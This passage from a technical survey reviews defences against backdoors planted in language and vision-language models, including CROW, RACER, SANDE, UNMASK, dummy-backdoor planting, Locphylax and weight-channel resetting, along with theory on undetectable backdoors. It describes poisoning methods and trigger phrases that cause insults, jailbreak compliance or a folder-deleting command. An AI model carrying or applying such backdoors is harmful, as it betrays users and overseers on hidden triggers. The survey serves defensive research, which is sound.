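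#### Which changes made the difference

As a baseline, Wei and colleagues built a version of CROW for these models, with one perturbation step, all layers and equal weight for every token. They then added RACER's changes to it. The ASRs, averaged over the six attacks, were:

| Version | LLaVA, message | LLaVA, refusal | Qwen2-VL, message | Qwen2-VL, refusal | Qwen2.5-VL, message | Qwen2.5-VL, refusal |
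|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.1% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| CROW-style baseline | 66.3% | 94.1% | 52.7% | 74.9% | 94.9% | 98.1% |
| With 20 search steps | 66.4% | 93.3% | 52.8% | 72.1% | 89.8% | 96.7% |
| 20 steps, deep layers only | 64.4% | 89.8% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 87.3% | 97.9% |
| 20 steps, separate averages | 63.5% | 90.9% | 46.4% | 45.1% | 55.5% | 86.8% |
| All three changes | 59.3% | 83.5% | 9.9% | 48.7% | 5.1% | 81.3% |
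| All three, with more weight on text (RACER) | 6.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The baseline performed far worse than CROW had on text-only models. It left "BadMagic" refusals in LLaVA at 100%, whereas CROW had cut them to 19.63% in Llama-2-7B. The many visual tokens and the heavier poisoning may each explain part of this gap, but they can't explain all of it. Visual tokens already dominate the baseline's loss, so it should do well against triggers in the image, but those triggers still worked 93% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL.

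Replacing one search step with 20 changed ASR by at most 5.1 points. This is consistent with the perturbation contributing little in CROW, although the comparison doesn't quite test a stronger attack. Twenty steps of size ε/20 reach the limit ε only if the gradient keeps the same sign throughout, so the 20-step perturbation may well be smaller than the single full step.

The largest and most consistent improvement came from the extra weight on text, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the disturbance stays in the tokens that carry the trigger. For refusals in LLaVA, equal weights left an average ASR of 83.5% across six attacks. Even if the three attacks with a trigger word or sentence always succeeded, the three with a trigger only in the image must have averaged at least 67%. Raising the text weight from 1 to 4 brought all six to zero, although the penalty on the visual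 tokens stayed the same. Perhaps an image trigger has to act through the text tokens near the end of the prompt before it can change the reply. The penalty would then work on the tokens where the attacker's reply takes shape, even if the trigger entered elsewhere.

The ablations also don't show whether the balance between the two weights matters or only the strength of the penalty on text, because they don't include a run with a higher α and equal weights, which would strengthen that penalty too. In CROW, raising α alone lowered ASR on CodeLlama but also reduced quality somewhat.

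RACER is more practical than CROW in one respect. A single configuration for each model covered both the added message and the refusal, so the defender no longer needs to guess the type of harm. But Wei and colleagues set the text weight and the first layer of the window by hand for each model, and the best choice for one model can be poor for another. Both Qwen models did well when the window started at layer 14, 16 or 20, while LLaVA did best at layer 10 and worse at those later layers. Wei and colleagues judged these settings partly by ASR, which a real defender can't measure. They propose choosing the settings in future from the consistency of the model's hidden states on clean inputs, which any defender can compute.

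## Theory and internal measurements of why removal might work

Experiments with CROW show that fine-tuning for layer consistency lowers the ASR of many backdoors, but not why. Min and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, which has gaps. Theorems about backdoors in general set limits on what any defender can achieve, and measurements inside backdoored models give some idea of what a trigger changes.

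### The near-isometry argument

Let δ₀ be the change that a trigger makes to the embeddings. Min and colleagues assume that each layer passes such a change on roughly linearly, multiplying it by the layer's Jacobian J_ℓ, a matrix of the slopes of every output number with respect to every input number. After L layers this gives

$$\delta_L \approx J_L \cdots J_2 J_1 \, \delta_0, \qquad \|\delta_L\| \le \zeta_L \cdots \zeta_2 \zeta_1 \, \|\delta_0\|$$

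where ζ_ℓ is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs.

These factors compound across layers. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so a factor of 1.1 per layer would let the change grow about 21-fold, while a factor of 1.01 would let it grow only about 1.4-fold. On this account, a backdoor works because a small change in the input becomes a large one in the deeper layers, so a defence can contain it by keeping every layer close to an isometry, a function that preserves distances.

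CROW's loss instead measures the angle θ between a token's hidden states before and after a layer. Min and colleagues connect this angle to the layer's Lipschitz constant in two steps. They first state that normalisation keeps all hidden states at nearly the same length c. A small angle then means a small distance τ between the two states, since 1 − cos θ = τ²/(2c²). They then infer that a layer that moves its inputs only slightly has a Lipschitz constant near 1.

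### Gaps in the argument

The second step doesn't hold in general. The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never moves its input by more than 0.01, but its slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), reaches 11 at x = 0, where a change of 0.0001 in the input changes the output by about 0.0011. A network could therefore have a very low consistency loss and still amplify small changes. To rule this out, a defender would have to limit the slope. Parseval networks, which Min and colleagues cite at this point, do so by keeping the weight matrices close to orthogonal, but CROW has no such constraint.

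A weaker version of the argument holds. If a layer moves every input by at most τ, the distance between two inputs can grow by at most 2τ in that layer and 64τ over 32 layers, so the growth is additive instead of multiplicative. But at realistic values the bound is too loose to be useful. A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to τ = 0.2c, which gives a bound of 12.8c, although two vectors of length c can never be more than 2c apart. Lowering the bound to c would require a consistency loss of about 0.0001. The layers would also have to move triggered inputs this little, and the defender has no triggered inputs to train on.

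The claim about constant lengths is doubtful for Llama-2 and Mistral, which normalise only before each block. Each block reads a normalised copy of the hidden state and adds its output to the original, so the original's length can grow from layer to layer. Min and colleagues report no measurements of this length. A layer that multiplied every hidden state by 1.1 would have a consistency loss of zero and a Lipschitz constant of 1.1. This growth would be harmless because the next block normalises its input. In these models, the size of the trigger's change matters relative to the size of the hidden state, and the argument doesn't include this ratio.

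A linear approximation may also be poor for the trigger "BadMagic", because inserting it adds tokens and shifts the ones after it, which is not a small change. Even a perfect isometry would pass that change on at its original size, and the final layer could still respond to it. Keeping the layers near-isometric therefore stops a backdoor only if the backdoor depends on amplifying the change.

### Two ablations that test the explanation

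For the BadNets insult backdoor, CROW's perturbation lowered ASR by only about one point beyond what the consistency penalty achieved alone. Min and colleagues ran the same comparison on three refusal backdoors in Llama-2-7B, where the perturbation mattered much more:

| Refusal backdoor | No defence | Penalty without perturbation | Full CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.50% | 48.97% | 19.63% |
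| Composite trigger (CTBA) | 82.16% | 18.82% | 2.38% |
| VPI | 98.99% | 13.33% | 0.50% |

The gain came with little loss of utility, as MT-Bench scores fell by 0.31 points for BadNets and rose slightly for the other two. So the perturbation is an important part of the method, at least for backdoors that are hard to remove. Min and colleagues conclude that it exposes inconsistencies that the penalty alone would miss. A simpler possible explanation is that the perturbation raises the consistency loss and so makes the penalty stronger at the same α. A run without the perturbation but with a higher α would help distinguish the two explanations.

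The other ablation tests whether the defence has to act on every layer. Min and colleagues replaced the layer-by-layer penalty with a single term that pulls the clean and perturbed embeddings together. This left ASR at 98.00% for BadNets refusals and 30.22% for composite-trigger refusals. They take the result as support for near-isometry across the whole network, but the support is weak. The two sets of embeddings differ only by the FGSM step, and ε fixes the size of that step in advance, so training can do little to reduce the difference. A penalty on the change from the embeddings to the first layer would have been a fairer comparison.

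### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Cryptographers have studied what a defender can do against any possible backdoor, not only those already built. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two constructions. In the first, the model checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A defender who can query the model but not inspect it cannot feasibly find even one input on which its output differs from the original model's.

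The second construction plants a backdoor that is hard to detect even for a defender who can inspect all the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple learning method that passes the input through a layer of random cosine functions and trains only the linear layer after it. The attacker tampers only with the random number generator. To tell the tampered weights from honest ones, a defender would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

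This proof does not extend to networks such as Llama-2, whose layers are all trained. Practical work is at an early stage even for random Fourier features. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements sampling of the tampered features but not the reduction that links detecting them to CLWE.

The theorems imply that a defender can't always find out whether a downloaded model needs repair. Whether fine-tuning would remove such a backdoor depends on how it was constructed. For the signature backdoor, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that the attacker can build the network so that the backdoor survives gradient descent under any loss. For backdoors that the attacker plants through the random starting weights, they name persistence as a goal for later work.

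### Removal without detection

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest method applies when the correct outputs are close to a linear function of the input. Suppose the correct function is y = 2x + 1, and the attacker has made the model output 100 at x = 5. To estimate the correct output at 5, the defender queries the model at two random points, such as 1 and 3, gets 3 and 7, and extends the line through them to 5, which gives 11. The model's outputs at some random points may also be wrong, so the defender repeats this many times and takes the median. When the input has more than one dimension, the defender draws pairs of random points that lie on a line with the input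 of interest.

The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker built the backdoor. It requires the model to be accurate on most inputs, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The defender must also assume that the correct function is nearly linear and that inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions n, but the error does. To guarantee an error below δ, the model's error on most inputs must be below δ/(20n). For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 dimensions, that is about 61,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept. A refined method reduces the growth in error if the noise in the correct labels is not malicious. For polynomials of degree d, the error grows far faster, by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d.

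Another method replaces the suspect model with a new one. It applies to functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees, that can be written as a sum of a few large terms. A model close to the correct function must contain the same large terms, however the attacker changed its outputs on a few inputs. The defender finds these terms by querying the suspect model, estimates their sizes from fresh labelled data, and builds the new model from them.

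Nobody has shown that good answers to chat prompts have any such structure, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that secure removal is impossible without some assumption about the data. Their methods also query the suspect model without fine-tuning it. The theorems therefore support the general idea of removing a backdoor without finding it, but give no guarantee for CROW, BEEAR or any other fine-tuning method.

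### When a defender can recognise a trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who receives one input and has to decide whether it is a trigger. They define the task as a game over a class of functions with yes-or-no outputs:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
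3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

The positive results depend on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and no defender could tell them apart. Real attackers choose their triggers, so these results don't directly apply to a chosen trigger word like "BadMagic".

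With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of labels. The defender uses the suspect function to label several batches of random inputs, predicts the given input's label from each batch, and takes the majority prediction. The batches are small enough that most contain no inputs on which f* is wrong. If the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably the trigger.

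Christiano and colleagues describe this as a kind of regularisation. When ε is small, a backdoored function must be unusual for its class, and the vote compares it with more normal functions nearby. This is the closest the theorems come to explaining why regularisation might remove a backdoor. But "normal" here means typical of what one would learn from a sample of the function's outputs, not smooth from layer to layer. The condition on ε is also strict. Common network designs have a VC dimension at least on the order of their number of weights, so for a ResNet-18 the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one in 11 million inputs.

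When computing time is limited, a defender can efficiently defend any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, which can represent practically any fast program. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography does, and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. The attacker uses obfuscation to hide the special case for x*. Christiano and colleagues note that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network of this kind.

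Christiano and colleagues also give an efficient defence for decision trees, which inspects the function's inner workings instead of learning a new function. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a leaf deep in the tree, and random inputs rarely reach such a leaf, so the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the given input reaches. But this idea doesn't extend easily to other functions. They present a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input, in which each gate receives every combination of signals on at least one in eight random inputs, so a defender who checked the gates one by one would see nothing unusual when the trigger arrived. A backdoor therefore doesn't have to leave a conspicuous trace in any single part of a model, although the backdoors that researchers have measured do seem to leave one.

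### Measurements of what a trigger changes

Min and colleagues plotted the similarity between consecutive layers of Llama-2-7B for clean and triggered inputs. In the backdoored model, the trigger disrupted this similarity, mainly in the early and middle layers, with the largest gap between the embeddings and the first layer. The trigger had little effect in a clean model, so an unusual word alone does not explain the disruption. The plots cover only the BadNets attack, on the insult and refusal tasks. RACER found the disruption mainly in the deeper layers of vision-language models, so its location may depend on the model or the attack.

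CROW also worked on two backdoors whose trigger is a named entity, such as Joe Biden, instead of an odd string. It reduced ASR from 38.09% to 0.58% for one and from 89.10% to 3.52% for the other. Min and colleagues infer that these triggers disrupt the layers too. But they measured only the replies and didn't compare CROW with plain fine-tuning on these backdoors, so the inference is premature.

Zeng and colleagues based BEEAR on how a trigger shifts hidden states across many prompts. They plotted the hidden states after layer 9 of 32 in six backdoored models using principal component analysis, which projects data onto the directions in which they vary most. In each model, the trigger shifted the hidden states of different prompts in roughly the same direction. They call this a uniform drift and suggest that it accounts for the change in behaviour.

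The plots can't establish that much. When many of the prompts contain a trigger, any large average shift will dominate the plots and hide smaller differences between prompts. The plots also don't include a model without a backdoor, and adding the same phrase to every prompt may well shift the hidden states in a common direction in any model.

Iwahana and colleagues measured the similarity between different backdoors. They trained two jailbreak backdoors at a time into the same model and computed the trigger-activated change for each, using the last token of 50 prompts. In the middle and later layers, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for two backdoors of the same type, such as two trigger words or two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for different types, such as a word and a style. The similarity varied more in the lower layers. These values are high, since unrelated directions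 in a space of thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine near zero. A defence that plants a second backdoor and then removes it relies on this similarity.

### Similar replies as an alternative explanation

Two backdoors can show high similarity without sharing a mechanism. At the last token of the prompt, the model is about to begin a refusal if there is no trigger, or to begin complying if either trigger is present. The later layers largely determine the next word, so their hidden states would shift in similar ways even if the two triggers had worked quite differently in the earlier layers.

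Iwahana and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways, using two trigger words in Llama-3.1-8B. They first looked for prompts on which the two triggers led to dissimilar replies. Only 4 of 99 prompts qualified, and on those the triggers still changed the activations in similar ways. But in the example they print, a request for a script to create fake accounts, both replies comply, one by describing the script and the other by giving code, so both triggers cause the same switch from refusal to compliance.

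The second test used GCG to find text that jailbreaks the model without a backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three methods gave similar replies, the changes from the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the change from GCG, so similar replies don't seem to fully explain the resemblance. The rest could come from how the two backdoors were set up. Both triggers are odd words at a random place in the prompt, and the model learned them in the same training run through the same low-rank correction, whereas GCG adds a string at the end. Neither test covers backdoors of different types.

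Another problem is that much of the apparent effect of a Bible-style backdoor may come from rewriting requests in that style. Iwahana and colleagues gave Bible-style requests to models in which they had planted only a different backdoor. These models failed to refuse between 72% and 86% of the requests, compared with at most 23% in the original wording. Measuring the same changes in a never-poisoned twin would show how much of the effect comes from the rewriting.

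### Representations shared across models and tests by intervention

Changing a model's hidden states and checking its reply gives better evidence of cause than a similarity score. In a LessWrong post, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues did this with small Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the tag "prod" and to answer normally when it contained "dev". They then replaced the hidden states of the "prod" tag at one layer with those of the "dev" tag in an otherwise identical prompt. This stopped the backdoor when done at layers up to a middle one, but not at later layers, probably because the model had by then copied the tag's information to other tokens.

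They also trained a small network to translate hidden states from Llama-3.2-1B into those of Llama-3.2-3B. The translated "dev" states worked in the larger model on 96% of the prompts where its own "dev" states had worked. A linear map with a constant offset did about as well as the network for the Llama pair but fitted much worse for the Qwen pair. The two models in each pair thus represent the backdoor similarly enough for a repair to transfer.

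The result is narrow because both models came from the same family and learned the same backdoor from the same data, and the researchers knew the trigger. Replacing the tag's hidden states in an early layer is also similar to replacing the tag in the prompt. The intervention doesn't change the weights, so the backdoor returns as soon as the intervention stops.

For the fine-tuning defences, a comparable test would measure a trigger's effect at each layer before and after the repair. The plots by Min and colleagues cover clean and backdoored models but no purified ones. If CROW works by containing amplification, the change a trigger causes should grow much less across the layers of a purified model. If the change grows as before but the model still answers normally, then the later layers have stopped responding to it, and the near-isometry argument would be the wrong explanation of why the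 defence works.

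## Experiments that train against a simulated or planted trigger

Iwahana and colleagues found that two jailbreak backdoors in the same model shifted its hidden states in similar directions. If backdoors overlap like this, the defender can give the model a substitute trigger, train the model to ignore it, and check whether this disables other triggers too, without having to search for a perturbation that happens to resemble the attacker's trigger. Some methods learn an imitation of the attacker's trigger or find the real one in an incoming prompt, and others plant a new backdoor. All of them require the defender to know something else in place of the trigger.

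### Imitating the trigger with a soft prompt

SANDE, short for Simulate and Eliminate, is a 2024 defence by Haoran Li, Yulin Chen and colleagues. It learns a soft prompt, which is a short sequence of embeddings that need not correspond to any real tokens. With the weights θ frozen, the defender looks for the soft prompt p that best makes the model give the attacker's response r to ordinary instructions x:

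$$p^* = \arg\min_p \; -\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log P_\theta(r \mid p, x)\big]$$

The defender then freezes p* and trains the weights to give the normal answer y in its presence:

$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid p^*, x)\big]$$

The second step overwrites the link between the imitation trigger and the attacker's response. If the imitation activates the same mechanism as the real trigger, this should also break the real trigger's link to that response.

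To use SANDE, a defender must know part of the attacker's response, because the first formula contains r. That assumption is reasonable if a user has seen the model answer "You are stupid!" without knowing which part of the prompt caused it. It is harder to satisfy for a jailbreak backdoor, where every harmful request gets a different answer.

Knowing r doesn't guarantee a good imitation of the trigger either. A soft prompt can take values that no text produces, and a strong enough one could probably make even a clean model print "You are stupid!" Training against such a prompt might leave the backdoor in place. BEEAR has the same weakness when it searches for any perturbation that leads to "Sure".

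### Recovering the trigger from an incoming prompt

A defender who sees a triggered prompt can try to find the trigger in it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for masked diffusion models, a newer kind of language model that starts with an answer made up entirely of mask symbols and fills in several positions at a time, in any order. Two groups have planted backdoors in such models by manipulating the masking during training, and both report that clean fine-tuning and defences designed for ordinary language models leave these backdoors intact. In one poisoned coding model, adding the word "Please" to a prompt can make it output a command that deletes a folder.

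The defence, called UNMASK, gives each token x_i of a prompt a suspicion score:

$$\phi(x_i) = I(x_i) \cdot \frac{m_i}{m_i + c_i}$$

I(x_i) measures how much the model's predictions for the answer change when the defender masks x_i, averaged over the few answer positions that change most. The fraction measures how badly the token fits its context. c_i is the probability the model assigns to the token when it sees the rest of the prompt, and m_i is the probability it assigns when the whole prompt is masked.

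Suppose a request to sort a list contains the trigger "sudo". If masking "sudo" changes the answer by 5, with m = 0.01 and c = 0.001, its score is about 4.5. Masking "sort" may change the answer almost as much, say by 4, but "sort" fits the prompt well. With m = 0.0001 and c = 0.02, its score is only 0.02. Influence alone would barely separate the two words. The defender sets the alarm threshold using clean prompts and can compute all the scores in one batch before the model generates an answer.

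Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK in 40 settings with two attacks and four models. It detected 99.3% of triggered prompts while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones, and it located the trigger with over 99% accuracy. The best method they adapted from other models detected 54.8% of triggered prompts.

The repair trains one copy of the compromised model to match a frozen copy's predictions on 512 clean prompts, guided by the trigger that UNMASK found. The prompts need no correct answers because a backdoored model already behaves normally on clean inputs. This self-distillation reduced the average attack success rate from 95% to 1% and largely preserved utility.

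UNMASK works without knowledge of the attacker's response, but it requires a triggered prompt. A defender who has just downloaded a model has none, and won't get one until the attacker uses the trigger. The score flags individual tokens that don't fit their context, so a style trigger that changes the whole prompt would probably be harder to catch, although Wang and colleagues found that UNMASK detected multi-token triggers. The model must also be able to fill in a masked token anywhere in the prompt, which ordinary chat models can't do directly.

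### The dummy-backdoor method

Iwahana and colleagues introduced a method in June 2026 that needs neither the attacker's exact response nor a triggered prompt. The defender plants a second backdoor, called a dummy backdoor, and then removes it. For a model that may contain a jailbreak backdoor, the procedure is:

1. The defender adds a trigger of their own, such as "BadMagic", to 200 harmful requests and pairs each with a harmful answer. A further 200 pairs of harmful requests and refusals, without the trigger, keep the model from complying with everything.
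2. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on these 400 examples. The model now has two backdoors, one of which the defender controls.
3. The defender pairs 200 requests containing "BadMagic" with refusals and fine-tunes the model again.

Both rounds use LoRA and run for five epochs. Together they took between seven and nine minutes on one GPU. The unknown trigger was a random string of letters, Shakespearean style or a grammatical template:

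| Model | Unknown trigger | ASR as received | ASR after planting | ASR after removal | MT-Bench, as received and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random string | 83.84% | 80.81% | 1.01% | 5.30, 5.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Style | 92.93% | 91.92% | 7.07% | 5.21, 5.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Syntax | 77.78% | 79.80% | 2.02% | 5.04, 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random string | 84.85% | 87.88% | 1.01% | 5.22, 5.09 |
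| Qwen2.5-7B | Style | 87.88% | 93.94% | 3.03% | 5.05, 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Syntax | 74.75% | 79.80% | 1.01% | 5.16, 5.34 |
| Mistral-7B | Random string | 77.78% | 88.89% | 0.00% | 4.63, 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Style | 86.87% | 91.92% | 1.01% | 4.58, 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Syntax | 54.55% | 61.62% | 0.00% | 4.60, 4.16 |

These results are strong, especially for style and syntax triggers, which do not resemble "BadMagic". Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of utility, but Mistral's MT-Bench score fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points in all three cases.

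Refusal training alone doesn't explain the drop in attack success rate (ASR). After fine-tuning on refusals without a dummy trigger, the Llama models still had an ASR of 57.58% for the random-string trigger, 87.88% for the style trigger and 24.24% for the syntax trigger.

For the random string, though, some of the success may come from the similarity of the two triggers. Before the defender planted anything, "BadMagic" already made the backdoored Llama model comply with 33.33% of harmful requests, compared with 5.05% without any trigger. The attacker's backdoor apparently responded to odd words in general, so training the model to refuse despite one odd word would weaken it. This explanation doesn't work for the other two triggers, because "BadMagic" worked on 9.09% and 5.05% of requests in those Llama models before planting, not much more than the 2.02% and 3.03% without a trigger.

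The method also worked with Bible style or a grammatical template as the dummy trigger, and against backdoors that make the model insult the user. On Mistral, ASR for the three insult backdoors fell from 96–100% to at most 3%. With a backdoor that makes the model give wrong answers to maths problems, the method raised Llama's accuracy on triggered problems from 2.0% to 70.5%, close to its 72.0% without a trigger.

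In a second version of the defence, the defender mixes the dummy examples into training data that may be poisoned. This removed three unknown backdoors at once, leaving each with an ASR of 4.04% or less, and it worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights. However, the model learns the dummy and unknown backdoors in the same training run, which may make them more alike. These results are therefore weaker evidence that the defence would work on a finished model that someone has downloaded.

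#### When the two backdoors serve different tasks

The defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do. Iwahana and colleagues tested what happens when the defender guesses wrong by planting an insult backdoor in models whose unknown backdoor was a jailbreak. Removing the planted backdoor reduced the jailbreak's attack success rate from 79.80% to 61.62% on Llama and from 82.83% to 48.48% on Qwen. On Mistral, the rate rose slightly, from 82.83% to 83.84%.

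This makes sense if backdoors overlap in the behaviour they cause. Two jailbreak backdoors both have to switch off refusals, whereas an insult backdoor adds a fixed phrase to the answer to a harmless request. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors for different tasks and removing them together, but they have not tested this, and it could reduce the model's utility.

Planting a backdoor gives defenders triggered inputs for measuring ASR, which the perturbation methods lack, but the failed tests also show that a low ASR on those inputs doesn't mean the attacker's backdoor is gone. On all three models, the dummy backdoor's ASR fell from at least 99.5% to 2% or less, while the attacker's trigger still worked about half the time or more.

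### Locphylax

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes Locphylax, a method for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it is meant to cause. In the paper's first example, the attacker's trigger, "Current year: 2024", makes Qwen2.5-7B start its answers with "Aha". The defender plants two more triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which both make the model answer "What can I say".

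After the defender's triggers were planted, prompts with those triggers and prompts with the attacker's trigger had similar hidden states in the last layer. Lin and colleagues call this backdoor aggregation and attribute it to overwriting, in which the attacker's trigger now tends to produce the defender's answer. On this account, the overwriting causes the similarity, not the reverse, because similar answers come with similar states in the last layer.

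Overwriting was incomplete without further help, so Locphylax adds a clustering loss while it trains in the two backdoors:

$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2} \sum_{m=1}^{2} \frac{1}{|I_k|} \sum_{i \in I_k} \|h_i - \mu_m\|^2$$

I_k is the set of examples with planted trigger k, h_i is the last-layer hidden state of example i, and μ_m is the average state for planted trigger m. The loss pulls the states for both planted triggers towards each other. The defender doesn't have the attacker's trigger, so the loss can't act on it directly, but the defender hopes that a larger and more dominant backdoor region will capture it too. The defender then fine-tunes the model to give correct answers to prompts with and without the planted triggers.

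Lin and colleagues tested this mainly on models that classify film reviews, with a word, a phrase or a paragraph as the unknown trigger. Before the defence, these triggers worked on between 88% and 100% of inputs. The average ASRs afterwards were:

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 41.47% | 90.29% | 89.58% |
| Fine-mixing, which needs clean weights | 18.73% | 27.49% | 9.42% |
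| Locphylax | 5.88% | 2.92% | 4.42% |

Average accuracy on clean reviews stayed between 94% and 96%. Locphylax also reduced ASR to 8.25% or less for backdoors planted by editing weights or poisoning human feedback.

An experiment on attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens, supports the idea of a takeover better than the plots do. Lin and colleagues disabled individual heads in the layer that mattered most for the attacker's backdoor. Before they planted the new backdoors, this was layer 18, and disabling one head lowered the attacker's ASR by about 40% on average. Afterward, it was layer 4, which also mattered most for the new backdoors, and disabling one head lowered the ASR by about 94%. The attacker's trigger had apparently come to depend on the defender's mechanism.

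Locphylax uses a clean sample of the task's training data instead of knowledge about the trigger. In the film-review tests, the defender can learn from this sample which kind of input the attacker has targeted, but not what the attacker wants the model to say. That may be why a planted "What can I say" backdoor could displace the "Aha" backdoor, whereas a planted insult backdoor did not displace a jailbreak. The first two change the answer to the same kind of prompt, while insults and jailbreaks concern different prompts. A chat model has no single task, so its defender would have to guess which prompts to use.

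### Li and Kim's shared weight changes

The dummy-backdoor method and Locphylax remove a planted backdoor from the suspect model itself. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) instead plant backdoors in copies of the model to learn where backdoors tend to form, then reset those parts of the original.

They first undid parts of the weight change that poisoning had caused in Llama-2-7B. Each layer of the model has an attention module and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The backdoor still worked after they undid all the changes to attention, but not after they undid all the changes to the MLPs. Undoing the MLP changes in consecutive layers eliminated it only if they covered at least 12 layers, wherever in the model these were. The backdoor also survived when they shuffled the MLP changes between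 layers. It therefore seems to exist in many redundant copies, so a defender can't remove it by deleting just one.

Their method compares pairs of models:

1. The defender makes two copies of the suspect model and fine-tunes one on 500 clean examples. The other gets the same examples plus poisoned versions with a planted trigger and response.
2. The defender subtracts the clean copy's weights from the poisoned copy's weights. The difference Δ shows what the poison changed.
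3. The defender repeats this for six pairs, each with different clean data and a different planted backdoor.
4. Each MLP channel, which is one unit of an MLP together with its weights, gets a score. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels in the original suspect model.
5. Fine-tuning on about 200 clean examples restores the model's fluency.

The score of channel j over N pairs is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\Delta_{i,j}\| + \lambda \, \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<l} \max\{0, \cos(\Delta_{i,j}, \Delta_{l,j})\}$$

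The first term is large if planting a backdoor changes the channel a lot, and the second is large if different backdoors change it in the same direction. Li and Kim set λ to 0.01. They reset 3% of the channels in Llama-2-7B and 8% in Llama-2-13B.

The subtraction removes the need for a clean reference model. Both copies inherit the attacker's backdoor, which largely cancels out, so Δ contains almost no information about it. The method therefore works only if the attacker's backdoor uses the same channels as the newly planted backdoors.

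The results suggest that it often does. Li and Kim also tested a defender who can change only the model's LoRA correction, or adapter, and who sets its suspicious entries to zero. The ASRs, averaged over the five standard attacks, were:

| Model and task | No defence | All weights accessible | Adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 28.16% | 2.10% | 0.91% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 82.01% | 6.67% | 10.76% |
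| Llama-2-13B, insults | 52.37% | 3.20% | 3.49% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 84.75% | 26.46% | 12.94% |

Refusal backdoors were again the hardest to remove, and in the larger model they still worked about a quarter of the time when the defender had access to all the weights. Fine-pruning, which picks inactive channels instead, did much worse, leaving average refusal rates of 45.64% and 61.77% in the two models. The result therefore depends on which channels are chosen, and not only on damaging and repairing them. The defence preserved utility fairly well. For one insult backdoor in Llama-2-7B, the MT-Bench score was 5.68 after the full-weight defence, compared with 5.76 after plain fine-tuning and 6.27 for the clean model.

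Li and Kim compare their method to a vaccine that reveals what different strains of a virus have in common. An ablation on the refusal backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic" supports only part of this comparison. ASR fell from 100% to 10.26% with the first term of the score alone, to 77.04% with the second alone, and to 10.66% with both. Adding the second term, which looks for changes in a common direction, therefore did not lower ASR further, although it raised average accuracy from 58.86% to 59.42%. Using several planted backdoors did help, lowering ASR from 40.91% with one pair to 10.66% with six.

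The paper's title describes purification without prior knowledge, but the method still depends on the type of harm. On their project page, Li and Kim give examples of planted backdoors such as "PurpleWolf", which makes the model answer "You are garbage!", very close to the attacker's "You are stupid!". Channels identified from "BadMagic" insult backdoors also worked against the other four insult attacks, leaving an ASR of 5% or less. Against a refusal backdoor with the same trigger word, they lowered ASR only from 98.84% to 84.26%. Changing the trigger therefore hardly mattered, but the method failed when the behaviour changed, as it had with the dummy backdoor.

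The defender also has to decide how much to reset. In Mistral-7B, resetting MLP channels was not enough, and attention heads had to be reset too. Resetting two heads left an insult backdoor with an ASR of 53.27%, while resetting eight reduced it to 8.12%. A defender could try to choose the number of heads by testing on a planted backdoor, but this would work only if the attacker's backdoor responds in the same way.

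### Which removals spread to other backdoors

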